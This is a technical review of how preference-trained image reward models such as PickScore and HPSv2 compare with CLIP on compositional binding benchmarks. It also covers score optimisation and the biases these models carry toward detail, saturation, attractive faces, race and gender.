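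The published scores let us calculate a minimum for how often a model makes the same choice twice in a test. If it passes a share $r$ of the tests by getting both choices right, and gets both wrong no more often than that, it must make the same choice twice in at least $1 - 2r$ of them.

| Model, on Winoground | Same image for both captions | Same caption for both images |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 50% | 50% |
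| CLIP ViT-L/14 | at least 77% | at least 44% |
| PickScore | at least 75% | at least 52% |
| HPSv2 | at least 84% | at least 77% |

The first column shows that the wording of the prompt seldom changes which image HPSv2 prefers in these tests, which is a problem for anyone using it to choose between images. HPSv2 may still have information about binding when it fails a test, but the effect on the score may be too small to outweigh its general preference for one image.

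Adding the scores of the two right combinations and subtracting those of the two wrong ones would distinguish these cases:

$$s_{11} + s_{22} - s_{12} - s_{21} = c_{11} + c_{22} - c_{12} - c_{21}$$

Both $a$ and $b$ cancel, and a model with no information about the arrangement would get a positive sum half the time. Lin's team had all four scores for every test but didn't report this sum. Their results give only a lower limit on how often it is positive, because it must be positive in every test that counts towards the text score or the image score. The share of such tests is the text score plus the image score minus the group score. For VQAScore, explained below, that is 71.5%, well above half. For PickScore it is 29.5% and for HPSv2 15.3%, so their true shares could lie on either side of 50%. Running the two models on the Winoground images could settle this in an afternoon.

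### Did caption comparison suffer most?

Preference training never compares captions for the same image, so nothing in it preserves the model's ability to pick the right caption. The text score, which measures that ability, should therefore be more likely to fall than the image score.

HPSv2's results on Winoground fit this prediction. Its text score is 12.3 points below PickScore's, while its image score is only 4.7 points below. It also chooses the same caption for both images far more often than PickScore does, which is what a drifting $b$ would cause. PickScore's text score is close to ViT-L/14's, which is also compatible with the prediction because an unprotected ability doesn't have to get worse.

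Other results in the same table fit the prediction less well. On EqBen, HPSv2 trails PickScore by 7.8 points on the text score and 12.9 on the image score, so this time the image gap is larger, although with 140 tests the difference between the two gaps may be noise. ImageReward matches BLIP-2's text score on Winoground but falls six points short on the image score. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because BLIP-2 isn't ImageReward's real backbone. HPSv2 seems to have become worse at both kinds of comparison, and the evidence that its training hurt caption comparison in particular comes mostly from one benchmark.

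PickScore's best result is its EqBen image score, 39.3% compared with 35.0% for ViT-L/14. The difference is about six tests, or roughly one sampling error, which is too small to show an improvement, but it is evidence against the idea that preference training must make a model worse at comparing images. All three CLIP-type models have much higher image scores on EqBen than on Winoground. This may be because the two images in an EqBen test look more alike, which would make $a$ nearly the same for both and let a small difference in fit decide the result.

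### VQAScore with the same image encoder

VQAScore is the alternative that Lin and colleagues propose. It puts the caption into a question and asks a model that answers questions about images:

$$\text{VQAScore}(\text{image}, \text{text}) = P(\text{"Yes"} \mid \text{image}, \text{"Does this figure show 'text'? Please answer yes or no."})$$

The score is the probability that the model assigns to the answer "Yes". CLIP-FlanT5, the model developed for this purpose, feeds vectors for individual image patches into an 11-billion-parameter language model, which processes them together with the question.

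Those patch vectors come from the frozen image encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14, the same model as in the CLIP row. The usual cosine gives a group score of 7.8% on Winoground, while feeding the patches to the language model gives 46.0%. On tests that involve attributes but no counting, comparison or logic, the two methods reach 13.0% and 59.4%. CLIP's image encoder therefore contains much of the information about who has which attribute, at least before it condenses the patches into a single vector. This agrees with Koishigarina's probe results in simpler scenes.

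However, a bigger model alone doesn't help. When the team trained CLIP-FlanT5 only on captions, its group score was 11.0%, below chance. The score rose to 46.0% after further training on 665,000 examples from public question-answering datasets. Training on captions does little to make a model record which object is red, while many questions can't be answered without that information. Preference pairs seem closer to captions in this respect.

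### Agreement with ratings of generated images

Winoground's photographs and contrived captions are very different from the data PickScore and HPSv2 were trained on. *GenAI-Bench* (2024), by an overlapping team, tests both models on generated images. Professional designers wrote 1,600 prompts, six generators each made an image for every prompt, and three annotators rated how well each image matched its prompt on a scale from 1 to 5. "Basic" prompts involve objects, scenes, attributes and relations. "Advanced" prompts also require counting, comparison, logic, or telling apart several objects of the same kind.

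The benchmark counts how often, across all pairs of images, a model agrees with the annotators on which image matches its prompt better or whether the two are tied.

| Model | All prompts | Attributes, basic | Spatial relations, basic | Telling similar objects apart | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore (ViT-L/14) | 50.8% | 46.8% | 49.3% | 50.7% | 46.0% |
| PickScore | 57.1% | 57.7% | 57.2% | 54.0% | 47.9% |
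| HPSv2 | 49.6% | 48.4% | 49.6% | 51.7% | 44.4% |
| ImageReward | 56.6% | 55.8% | 58.3% | 55.3% | 46.6% |
| VQAScore | 64.1% | 63.8% | 64.5% | 58.0% | 58.3% |

PickScore beats CLIPScore here by nearly 11 points on basic prompts and about four on advanced ones. The attribute column doesn't isolate binding, because it includes prompts for a single object, such as one green pumpkin. A closer test is the set of prompts that require telling similar objects apart, such as two cats, one sleeping on the table and the other playing under it. PickScore leads by 3.3 points on those prompts.

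HPSv2 does no better than CLIPScore overall, which may be partly due to the benchmark's design. Each image shares its prompt with only five of the other 9,599 images, so almost every comparison is between images for different prompts. The drifting $b$ doesn't cancel in these comparisons, so a model could rank the images for each prompt perfectly and still score badly on the benchmark.

Results are mixed on the older benchmarks in the VQAScore paper. Three of them measure how often a matching image-prompt pair outscores a non-matching one. On DrawBench prompts, PickScore reaches 72.3%, while ViT-L/14 is close to chance at 49.1%. On images generated from COCO captions, ViT-L/14 leads with 63.7%, followed by PickScore at 61.5% and HPSv2 at 60.3%. These comparisons mix pairs from different prompts.

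Lin and colleagues also checked Pick-a-Pic's 500 test examples by hand, judged about half of the labels to be wrong, and kept 100 examples. On these, ViT-L/14 agreed with the users 76% of the time, PickScore 70% and HPSv2 69%. Preferring the prettier image isn't a mistake, so "wrong" presumably means that the chosen image fitted the prompt less well. If so, the filtering moved the test from preference towards fit to the prompt, and PickScore lost its lead even though it was trained on the same kind of images. With only 100 examples, though, the six-point gap between ViT-L/14 and PickScore is not much more than noise.

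### Choosing the best of nine images

GenAI-Rank, a companion dataset from the *GenAI-Bench* paper, avoids the problem with $b$. For 800 of the prompts, it contains nine images from Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and nine from DALL-E 3, and three annotators rated each of the 14,400 images. From each set of nine, each model selected the image it scored highest. The table shows how much higher the average rating of the selected images was than that of a randomly chosen image.

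| Chosen by | SDXL: basic / advanced / all | DALL-E 3: basic / advanced / all |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice (average rating) | 3.80 / 3.02 / 3.30 | 4.51 / 3.77 / 4.03 |
| CLIPScore | +0.12 / +0.04 / +0.07 | +0.02 / −0.04 / −0.02 |
| PickScore | +0.22 / +0.15 / +0.17 | +0.09 / +0.04 / +0.06 |
| HPSv2 | +0.19 / +0.13 / +0.15 | +0.09 / +0.01 / +0.04 |
| ImageReward | +0.16 / +0.13 / +0.14 | +0.01 / +0.06 / +0.05 |
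| VQAScore | +0.26 / +0.27 / +0.26 | +0.11 / +0.28 / +0.22 |
| The annotators' own ratings | +0.61 / +0.68 / +0.65 | +0.38 / +0.69 / +0.58 |

HPSv2 now nearly matches PickScore and improves SDXL's images twice as much as CLIPScore does, although it agreed with annotators no better than CLIPScore when the comparisons mixed prompts. This contrast supports the idea that much of HPSv2's poor performance on *GenAI-Bench*, and perhaps on Winoground's text score, comes from $b$ and doesn't affect its main use.

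The gains don't establish that preference training improved prompt matching, because the CLIP model in the comparison is again ViT-L/14. They could also come from $a$. A sharp picture with well-formed objects is more likely than a muddled one to show what the prompt asked for, so a model that ignored the prompt might also raise the ratings somewhat.

PickScore and HPSv2 seem to help almost nothing in choosing images that have the right number of objects with the right properties. Among DALL-E 3's images for advanced prompts, the best-rated is 0.69 above the average, so there is as much to gain from selection as with SDXL. Selecting by VQAScore gains 0.28, but selecting by PickScore gains only 0.04 and by HPSv2 only 0.01. DALL-E 3's images are mostly well made, so the good candidates probably differ from the bad ones mainly in object counts and properties. On SDXL's advanced prompts, where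 candidates probably also differ in how cleanly they show the objects, PickScore gains 0.15 and HPSv2 gains 0.13.

On SDXL, VQAScore gains about one and a half times as much as PickScore, which is less than the two- to threefold advantage over other methods given in the paper's summary. On DALL-E 3, it gains more than three times as much. The annotators' row is also somewhat inflated, because choosing by the ratings favours images that happened to be rated leniently.

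### Two objects in one picture

*Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models* (Kim, Jeong et al., 2024) introduced TIA2, a benchmark of 27,500 images that Stable Diffusion 2.1 made for 550 prompts. Three annotators marked whether each image matched its prompt. Each comparison is between two of the 50 images for the same prompt, so $b$ cancels here too. The figures below are the probability that a matching image outscores one that doesn't match.

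| Prompts | CLIP ViT-B/32 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects, such as "a cat and a dog" | 71.7% | 78.5% | 77.4% |
| One to six objects of one kind | 59.5% | 73.1% | 65.7% |
| Mixed prompts from four sources | 67.1% | 74.7% | 76.1% |

PickScore beats CLIP in every row, but the CLIP model used here is even further from PickScore's actual backbone than ViT-L/14 is. Kim and colleagues call the two-object prompts the "composition" set, which makes the result sound more relevant to binding than it is. These prompts contain nothing that could be swapped, so a bag-of-words model can check for a cat and a dog.

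More interesting is a correction that the paper applies to the scores. TextNorm divides the exponentiated reward for the real prompt $x_0$ by the sum over that prompt and a set of alternatives $x_1, \dots, x_m$:

$$r^X(x_0, y) = \frac{e^{r(x_0, y)/\tau}}{e^{r(x_0, y)/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{r(x_j, y)/\tau}}$$

Here $y$ is the image and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how sharply the scores separate. The image-only part $a$ multiplies every term by the same factor and cancels. The corrected score therefore depends only on how the image scores with one text compared with others, so TextNorm in effect makes the preference model compare captions again.

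Averaged over all of TIA2's prompts, plain PickScore ranks a matching image above a non-matching one 76.4% of the time. Correcting the score with alternative captions written by a language model, such as "three dogs" for "two dogs", raises this to 78.0%. PickScore's caption comparisons must therefore still contain a good deal of information about which objects are present and how many, even though its training never rewarded those comparisons. This is the best evidence against the view that preference training ruins caption comparison.

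With random prompts as alternatives, the corrected score falls to 64.1%. Removing $a$ without adding a useful contrast lowers the score by 12 points, which suggests that a considerable part of PickScore's agreement with labels about fit comes from general image quality. The drop may also occur because random prompts are so easy to beat that the corrected scores cluster near 1.

TIA2's labels also help to estimate how much a model could learn about arrangement from preference data, because Stable Diffusion 2.1 was one of Pick-a-Pic's generators. It succeeded on 14.2% of images for prompts about spatial position. If that rate held for every such prompt, about 24% of pairs would have exactly one correct image. The same calculation gives 16% for colour prompts, where it succeeded 91.2% of the time. Both estimates are rough because each category has only ten prompts, and fewer real pairs would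 have exactly one correct image because success rates differ between prompts.

### Gains from optimising the scores

If these scores were blind to composition, raising them shouldn't help with it. Yet Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, found that it does. They adjusted the random noise $\varepsilon$ from which a generator $G$ starts, so as to increase a weighted sum of HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and CLIP's score:

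$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = \varepsilon_t + \eta \, \nabla_{\varepsilon}\left[K(\varepsilon_t) + \sum_i \lambda_i R_i\big(G(\varepsilon_t, p), p\big)\right]$$

The $R_i$ are the four scores for the prompt $p$, the $\lambda_i$ are their weights, and $\eta$ is the step size. The term $K$ keeps the noise at a length typical of random noise, because generators behave unpredictably outside that range. Eyring's team used generators that produce an image in one step, so the gradient is stable and takes little compute. They stopped after 50 updates, and each image took 20 to 50 seconds.

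Results on GenEval and T2I-CompBench, a similar benchmark, improved by more than 20% in some cases. The generator's weights never changed, so the improvement came from finding better starting points. This is evidence that the combination of scores responds to composition.

This result is weaker evidence about PickScore and HPSv2, because the summed reward also included ImageReward and CLIP's own score, which may account for much of the gain. T2I-CompBench also checks attributes by asking a BLIP model questions, and ImageReward is a fine-tuned BLIP, so images that exploit a flaw the two models share could score well on both. The gains on GenEval are more convincing because its object detector has no such connection to the rewards.

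ReNO improved GenEval scores, whereas the *Flow-GRPO* model trained on PickScore alone lost 9 to 12 points. The two methods differ in their mix of rewards and in how much they optimise. ReNO's fifty small steps near ordinary noise can only reach images that the generator might have produced anyway, much like picking the best of nine. Long training, as in *Flow-GRPO*, can change the generator's whole style. A score that depends a little on composition and mostly on general appeal could therefore help in ReNO but hurt in long training.

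Such optimisation can leave errors even after repeated updates. When Kasaei and colleagues ran ReNO with ImageReward alone, the images still lacked a blue book and a mouse that the prompts had asked for, showed a round rug instead of a rectangular one, and had the wrong number of shrimps and microphones. They concluded that no single score, and no combination chosen without checking, captures all aspects of composition.

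The CARINOX method selects its scores by how well they correlate with human judgments across different kinds of prompt. It starts from several noise samples, optimises each, and keeps the best result. On T2I-CompBench++, an extended version of T2I-CompBench, the average rose from 0.39 to 0.57 for Stable Diffusion Turbo and from 0.35 to 0.58 for a distilled PixArt-α, with the largest gains in colour, shape and texture. These gains come from the selected combination of scores and the wider search, so they don't show that either PickScore or HPS would do well alone. The need to select scores suggests that they differ in which errors they detect.

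### What training on PickScore does to long prompts

Arena-T2I Hard, a benchmark that Ban and colleagues published in June 2026, can be used to check their claim that PickScore mainly tracks aesthetic appeal. It has 310 prompts from users of a public image leaderboard, chosen because they are long (about 430 words on average) and contain many requirements. Gemini 3 Pro broke each prompt into about 30 yes/no questions, and Gemini 3 Flash answered them for every image. A question about the colour of a chair counts as failed if the image has no chair. Gemini 3 Flash was right on 93.0% of a separate set of 1,810 questions that a person had also answered.

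The team trained two generators on different rewards and measured the share of questions answered "yes". They repeated the measurement on DPG-Bench, an older set of shorter prompts.

| Reward used in training | SD3.5 Medium: Arena-T2I Hard / DPG-Bench | FLUX.1-dev: Arena-T2I Hard / DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.328 / 0.894 | 0.446 / 0.902 |
| PickScore | 0.353 / 0.894 | 0.463 / 0.919 |
| HPSv3 | 0.281 / 0.875 | 0.468 / 0.909 |
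| PickScore and a checklist | 0.405 / 0.915 | 0.529 / 0.935 |

Training on PickScore alone raised the share of satisfied requirements on the hard prompts by 2.5 points for one generator and 1.7 for the other. On DPG-Bench, it left one unchanged and improved the other. These results show no sign that PickScore made images less faithful to the prompt, although the paper describes a general trade-off in which preference rewards produce prettier but less faithful images. The increases are small enough that chance could explain them.

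Elsewhere in the same paper, however, FLUX.1-dev's checklist score fell by 1.1% during training on PickScore. That run used 1,000 ordinary prompts from the leaderboard, and a different model, Qwen3.5-27B, answered the questions. Together, the results show little change in either direction, which is consistent with a reward that mostly measures something else. The last row of the table supports the milder version of the claim. Adding a checklist reward gave three to five times the improvement of PickScore alone, so training on PickScore alone did not achieve most of the available gain.

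HPSv3 lowered SD3.5 Medium's result on the hard prompts by nearly five points, although its annotators were told to consider fit to the prompt. HPSv3 uses a vision-language model, so CLIP's separate encoders can't be the cause. People's votes may be part of the cause. Ban and colleagues argue that leaderboard popularity doesn't predict how well a system follows prompts. Recraft V4, for example, ranks 29th with voters but fourth of eleven on Arena-T2I Hard. Recraft V4 is an outlier, though. Across all eleven systems, the rank correlation between the leaderboard and the benchmark is about 0.64, so votes contain some information about fit, if only because better systems tend to be better at everything.

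The small gains on Arena-T2I Hard are also compatible with the GenEval losses in the *Flow-GRPO* experiment, which also used SD3.5 Medium. In the checklists for Ban's training prompts, more than a third of the questions don't depend on other questions, and most of these check only whether something is in the picture. A generator that draws each object more clearly would do better on those questions without improving at the exact numbers, colours and positions that GenEval checks.

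PickScore also uses only the beginning of such a prompt, because it kept CLIP's text encoder, which cuts off its input after 77 tokens (roughly 55 English words). It processes about an eighth of a 430-word prompt. Swapping two colours in the rest would leave the score exactly the same, however well the model had learned to match colours to objects.

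## Biases that preference data weaken and biases they add

Most prompts are far shorter than those in Arena-T2I Hard, so a picture has to contain many things its prompt doesn't mention. "A cat on a sofa", for example, doesn't specify the cushions, the light or the rest of the room. People often like an image better for such details, but CLIP may give it a lower score because of them.

### Why extra detail can lower the score

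Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, explain this penalty with information theory. They split the information in an image $v$ into a part $S$ that it shares with the text $t$ and a remainder $E$, which covers texture, atmosphere and everything else that the text leaves open. If $T$ is all the information in the text, CLIP's cosine is roughly

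$$\frac{S}{\sqrt{T\,(S+E)}}$$

Suppose a text contains 10 units of information. A plain image that shares 8 of them and adds 4 scores $8/\sqrt{10 \cdot 12} = 0.73$. A richer image that shares 9 and adds 16 scores $9/\sqrt{10 \cdot 25} = 0.57$, although it matches more of the text. On this account, CLIP's score rises while a generator is learning to follow prompts and falls once the generator mostly adds detail.

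The formula is an analogy, because CLIP doesn't compute any of these quantities. Geometry gives a similar result. Suppose that an image's vector, before CLIP scales it to length one, has a component $m$ in the direction of the text's vector and a component $d$ at right angles to it, which represents details the text doesn't mention. The cosine is then $m/\sqrt{m^2+d^2}$, which falls as $d$ grows. But this only happens if the image encoder records the unmentioned details. Ba's team also argue that contrastive training leaves little in the vector beyond what identifies the caption, and such an encoder would ignore most of the extra detail. The theory therefore doesn't settle how large the penalty is.

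### Richer images against preferred ones

To measure the penalty, the team took 360,000 short prompts from a later version of Pick-a-Pic and used language models to expand them with details and style words. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large then made an image from each expanded prompt. This gave each short prompt three images: one a user had rejected, one the user had preferred, and the new, richer one. The table gives the share of pairs in which each model ranks the supposedly better image higher.

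| Model | Preferred over rejected | Richer over preferred | Richer over rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3% | 52.8% | 63.8% |
| HPSv2 | 67.0% | 71.6% | 80.0% |
| PickScore | 74.8% | 75.4% | 86.9% |
| ImageReward | 64.6% | 58.0% | 68.8% |
| Aesthetic predictor, no prompt | 50.9% | 77.8% | 75.8% |
| ICT (Ba's team) | 64.7% | 100% | 100% |
| HP (Ba's team), no prompt | 65.0% | 100% | 100% |

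Ba and colleagues conclude that the preference models inherit CLIP's flaw, but their table suggests that fine-tuning removed much of it. CLIP ranks the richer image above the preferred one barely more often than chance. HPSv2 does so 19 points more often than CLIP, and PickScore 23 points more often. The paper cites OpenAI's CLIP for its CLIP result, although its own models start from CLIP-H, so the CLIP it tested may not be the exact model that HPSv2 and PickScore were fine-tuned from. That difference alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

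The test's labels are also questionable, because nobody compared the richer image with either of the first two. People chose only between those two, and the team labeled the richer image the best because of how they had made it. Experts checked 1,000 items and found that 97% of the prompts and 95% of the images met the requirements, but an image can meet the requirements without being the one people prefer. Some of PickScore's "errors" may be cases where a person would also have found the richer image overdone.

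The richer images also came from a newer generator than the others, so a model could score them higher for their cleaner shapes, regardless of the added detail. CLIP's 52.8% may therefore combine two effects, with better drawing raising the score and extra content lowering it.

### What a score of 100% means

The two models at the bottom of the table are the team's proposed remedy. The ICT score (for "image-contained text") gives an image no further credit once it contains what the text describes, and no penalty for containing more. For ordinary images, the training label is a capped cosine,

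$$C = \min\left(\frac{\text{CLIP}(v,t)}{\theta},\, 1\right)$$

where $\theta$ is the cosine at which an image counts as fully matching. The rejected image never gets a higher label than the preferred one, and the richer image always gets a label of 1. The team fine-tuned CLIP-H to reproduce these labels. The HP score (for "high preference") uses only the image, and its training ranks the richer image first, the preferred one second and the rejected one last.

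HP ranks the richer image first every time without seeing the prompt. The two sources of images must therefore look different whatever they depict, and a program that only recognised the output of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large would also get 100%. The training and test labels came from the same rule, so a perfect score means the models learned that rule.

On the pairs that people judged, ICT and HP do about as well as CLIP and nearly ten points worse than PickScore. Multiplying the two scores raises accuracy to 66.4%, still eight points below PickScore. The paper's headline gain of almost ten points over PickScore in average accuracy comes entirely from the constructed pairs.

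A study in which ten people compared images for 300 prompts gives better support for the remedy. They preferred images from a generator trained on HP to those from the original generator 70.9% of the time, and to those from a generator trained on PickScore 61.7% of the time. The constructed ranking evidently captures something people like, though the study doesn't distinguish a preference for detail from a preference for the newer generator's look.

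### The same generator with short and long prompts

Another of the team's experiments avoided differences between generators by comparing images within each one. The team gave six generators 800 short prompts and expanded versions of the same prompts, then compared the average scores of the two sets of images. For all six generators, the average CLIP, HPSv2 and PickScore scores were lower for the richer images from the expanded prompts, so the penalty survived fine-tuning in some form.

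The size of the penalty is harder to compare because the models use different scales. A rough way is to compare each model's drop with the range of its average scores across the six generators on short prompts. CLIP's cosine fell by 0.019 on average, which is 55% of its range of 0.034. HPSv2's score fell by about 11% of its range and PickScore's by about 8%. Both models inherited the penalty from CLIP, but by this measure, fine-tuning on preference data removed most of it.

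Removing the penalty altogether wouldn't always be an improvement. If the prompt is for a single green triangle in a minimalist style, an image full of other shapes should score lower.

### Vivid colours under HPSv2

Oversaturated colour is one of the most common complaints about generators trained on HPSv2. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, a model that generates an image token by token, with HPSv2 as its only reward. Both the reward and a separate aesthetic score rose, but the images became garish. The model also got worse at drawing the right objects in the right places, according to an object detector and a vision-language model that checks images against prompts. The measurements began to collapse soon after 1,200 training steps.

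Other results in the paper suggest the damage was less uniform. GPT-4o rated images for prompts that require general knowledge, such as one for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival. For the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, training on HPSv2 raised consistency with the prompt from 0.242 to 0.296 and realism from 0.355 to 0.452. For the 7-billion-parameter version, consistency fell from 0.434 to 0.416 and realism from 0.547 to 0.475. HPSv2 may still have been accurate enough to improve the weaker generator.

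Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, saw a more abrupt failure in FLUX.1-dev. HPSv2's score kept rising, but image quality collapsed at around step 160, with severe oversaturation. They blame part of this on the training method, which compares each image's reward $R_i$ with the others in a group made from the same prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

The advantage $A_i$ determines how strongly training reinforces an image. It is the image's score minus the mean score, divided by the standard deviation, so an image one standard deviation above the mean gets an advantage of 1 whether the standard deviation is 0.1 or 0.001. Because HPSv2 gives similar images nearly identical scores, this division can turn a trivial difference into a strong training signal.

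To test the explanation, the team took another reward, UnifiedReward, and replaced each image's score with the share of the other images it beat. This greatly reduced a drift towards dark pictures, so the training method clearly matters. Small differences still get amplified, because with eight images and no ties the win rates are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, however close the scores were. But the replacement does limit outliers, which may be why it helped. The largest possible advantage drops from about 2.6 to about 1.5.

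The direction of the drift still seems to come from the reward. With the same method and prompts, HPSv2 led to saturated images and UnifiedReward to dark ones. Adding CLIP's score to HPSv2 also changed the outcome:

| Reward for FLUX.1-dev | GenEval, overall | GenEval, counting | GenEval, attribute binding | T2I-CompBench, 2D positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 71.6 | 42.3 | 28.0 |
| HPSv2 | 59.3 | 62.8 | 34.8 | 22.1 |
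| HPSv2 and CLIP | 64.9 | 71.8 | 40.8 | 26.9 |

Adding CLIP as a second reward reversed most of the losses in counting and binding that HPSv2 had caused. The original CLIP model may be better than HPSv2 at judging whether an image fits its prompt, so its score corrected HPSv2's. Or any second reward might have helped by reducing HPSv2's share of the total. A run with CLIP as the only reward would help distinguish these explanations. Wang and colleagues list one among their baselines, but their results tables include CLIP only in combination with HPSv2. Without results from that run, the losses don't establish that HPSv2 is worse than its backbone at either counting or binding.

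### Distorted objects and the missing control

Hong's team also found duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head. These artifacts appeared under every reward the team tried, including an object detector with no preference training, so preference data can't be the only cause.

A direct test of the rewards used 202 pairs of images for the same prompts, one clean and one with artifacts. HPSv2 scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs (53%) and the distorted one higher in 94. With a sampling error of about 3.5 points, that result is indistinguishable from chance. ImageReward preferred the clean image in 68% of pairs, counting ties as half. The aesthetic predictor did so in only 42%, which suggests that the distorted images were often prettier.

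This is a poor result for a model that was supposed to learn about malformed hands from people's choices. But the test included neither PickScore nor plain CLIP, so it can't show whether fine-tuning reduced, worsened or didn't change the backbone's failure to detect them. The pairs may also be unusually hard for HPSv2 if some of the distorted images came from generators trained to raise its score.

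### CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2.1 under one method

In *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) used the right control by testing CLIP alongside the preference models. They trained FLUX.1-dev with a method called SRPO, using CLIP ViT-H/14, PickScore and HPSv2.1 as separate rewards. Images became more realistic and detailed with all three, though least with CLIP. Training was faster and more stable with PickScore than with HPSv2.1, but the final quality was similar. The team saw no reward hacking in any run.

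It would be easy to conclude that neither preference model has acquired a harmful taste in colour. However, SRPO removes the part of the score where such a taste would mostly be. It scores each image against two versions of the prompt, one with added words for a desired quality, such as realism, and one with words for an unwanted quality. The reward is the difference

$$r = u \cdot (v_{+} - v_{-})$$

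where $u$ is the image's vector and $v_{+}$ and $v_{-}$ are the vectors of the two texts. The image-only part $a$ is the same for both texts, so it cancels. If HPSv2.1 gives vivid images a bonus under every prompt, that bonus disappears too. The comparison has the right models, but a reward formula that hides the bias in question.

The same paper shows how much this cancellation can matter. In a study with 500 prompts, annotators gave the top grade for realism to 8.2% of the original generator's images. Four training methods that used HPSv2.1 directly as the reward achieved between 5.3% and 8.3%, while SRPO with the same reward model reached 38.9%. HPSv2.1 can apparently still distinguish a realistic photograph from an artificial-looking one when the text mentions the difference, even though it otherwise tends to score the artificial-looking one higher. Part of SRPO's lead must also come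 from explicitly asking for realism, which the other methods didn't do.

Shen and colleagues report that HPSv2 favours reddish images and PickScore purple ones. The two models share a backbone, so if both observations are right, at least one of these biases must have come from preference training. They also mention that some developers combine CLIPScore with HPSv2.1 because CLIP's tendency towards underexposed images offsets HPSv2.1's oversaturation. That would mean preference training added the bias towards vivid colours. This conclusion is plausible but provisional, because it relies on remarks about training experience rather than scores for the same picture at several levels of saturation.

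Such a test would require few resources and would show whether the Arena team's random colour changes made their reward model less sensitive to saturation.

The evidence on whether PickScore favours smooth images is contradictory. Shen's team say that it prefers smooth images with little detail, and found more oversmoothed or oversaturated results when they used it only in the last quarter of denoising. Ba's team report that training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo on PickScore added detail but distorted style and colour. Their attempt to train the same generator on CLIP failed completely, cutting its GenEval score from 0.69 to 0.13. The question of smoothness therefore remains open, with no usable CLIP run for comparison.

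### Attractive faces

The clearest bias that preference data add concerns faces. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) used an image-editing network to alter 100 celebrity portraits, changing one of 40 labelled attributes at a time, such as "young", "pale skin" or "attractive". They made each edit at four random strengths, which gave 16,000 images. They then scored each image with the text "a photo of a face" and calculated how strongly each model's scores correlated with edit strength.

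Of the 40 attributes, "Attractive" had the strongest correlation with the scores from PickScore (0.64), HPSv2.1 (0.68) and MPS (0.49). It isn't among CLIP's top five attributes, so its correlation with CLIP's score is at most that of the fifth, 0.27 in absolute value. Lipstick correlates negatively with CLIP's score (−0.31) but positively with PickScore's (0.51). The paper cites OpenAI's CLIP, which may again not be the exact backbone of the preference models, but the differences are large.

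The labels of a celebrity dataset define "attractive" here. An edit in that direction may also make a face younger, smoother or more heavily made up, and PickScore correlates strongly with "young" too (0.56). The bias is therefore towards a conventional kind of beauty, and the experiment can't show which of these traits matters most.

A study with 47 participants suggests that the bias toward attractive faces comes from people's choices. Participants ranked sets of four faces that they believed were all AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Mannering and colleagues compared only the real photographs, so generator flaws couldn't affect the result. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when the instructions asked about image fidelity, and the effect was stronger when the instructions asked about aesthetic preference.

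Annotators' instructions may explain some differences between preference models. Pick-a-Pic asked users which image they personally preferred, while ImageReward's annotators judged fidelity, fit to the prompt and harmlessness. ImageReward's correlation with attractiveness is only 0.30. ImageReward also has a different backbone, so the instructions may not be the only reason.

A preference model can reasonably predict that people will choose the more attractive face, but this becomes a mistake when someone reads the score as a measure of image quality or when the prompt asks for something else. In one example, a Stable Diffusion 1.5 face with visible flaws scored 20.52 on PickScore, while GPT-Image-2's deliberately unattractive version of it scored 20.03. The study also found that preference-aligned generators could ignore explicit requests for unattractive faces.

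### Race and gender

*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, April 2026) includes CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2 (which it calls HPS) in its audit. The team used ReNO, which adjusts a generator's starting noise to raise a score. The prompts described people at work, such as a doctor in a hospital, without mentioning race or gender. For each run, they first searched for noise that produced a person of a chosen race and gender, then optimised the reward and checked whether the person had changed.

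As a baseline, they also optimised a simple measure of fine pixel detail that requires no training data. The table shows how often the apparent race or gender changed. The first column averages the rates for people who initially appeared Asian, Black or Latino.

| Reward | Non-White to White | Woman to man | Man to woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-detail baseline | 20% | 9% | 3% |
| CLIP | 36% | 26% | 13% |
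| PickScore | 21% | 11% | 12% |
| HPSv2 | 89% | 16% | 13% |
| ImageReward | 76% | 39% | 10% |

CLIP turned more people White than the baseline did, PickScore turned about as many, and HPSv2 turned almost everyone White. PickScore and HPSv2 have the same architecture and backbone, so their difference must come from training, most likely from the preference data. PickScore isn't neutral either, since it turned 16% of White people Black, compared with 2% for the baseline and 8% for CLIP.

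Preference fine-tuning seems to have weakened CLIP's lean towards men. CLIP turned women into men twice as often as men into women, but this imbalance is much smaller in HPSv2 and absent in PickScore. However, HPSv2 shows a much stronger lean towards White people.

The comparison with CLIP is uncertain because the audit may have given the rewards unequal weight. It multiplied HPSv2's score by 5, PickScore's by 0.05 and CLIP's by 0.01. If HPSv2's score was a plain cosine and the other two were 100 times the cosine, as is common, HPSv2 and PickScore had equal weight and CLIP had only a fifth as much. A cap on the size of each optimization step may have reduced this difference. With more weight, optimizing for CLIP might have turned more people White, so the increase from CLIP to HPSv2 could be smaller than it looks. The reductions from CLIP to PickScore are more certain, because optimizing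 for PickScore produced changes less often despite its greater weight.

The team also used CLIP ViT-L/14 to classify race and gender, by comparing each image with portraits of people who had reported their own race and gender. Using one CLIP model to judge images optimised for another could introduce errors. But HPSv2 also favoured White people when it scored existing images, without any optimisation. It ranked matched images of White people highest and those of Asian people lowest, even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest". A preference that persists regardless of the prompt comes from the part of the score that depends only on the image. CLIP generally ranked Black people last, so HPSv2's bias isn't just a stronger version of CLIP's.

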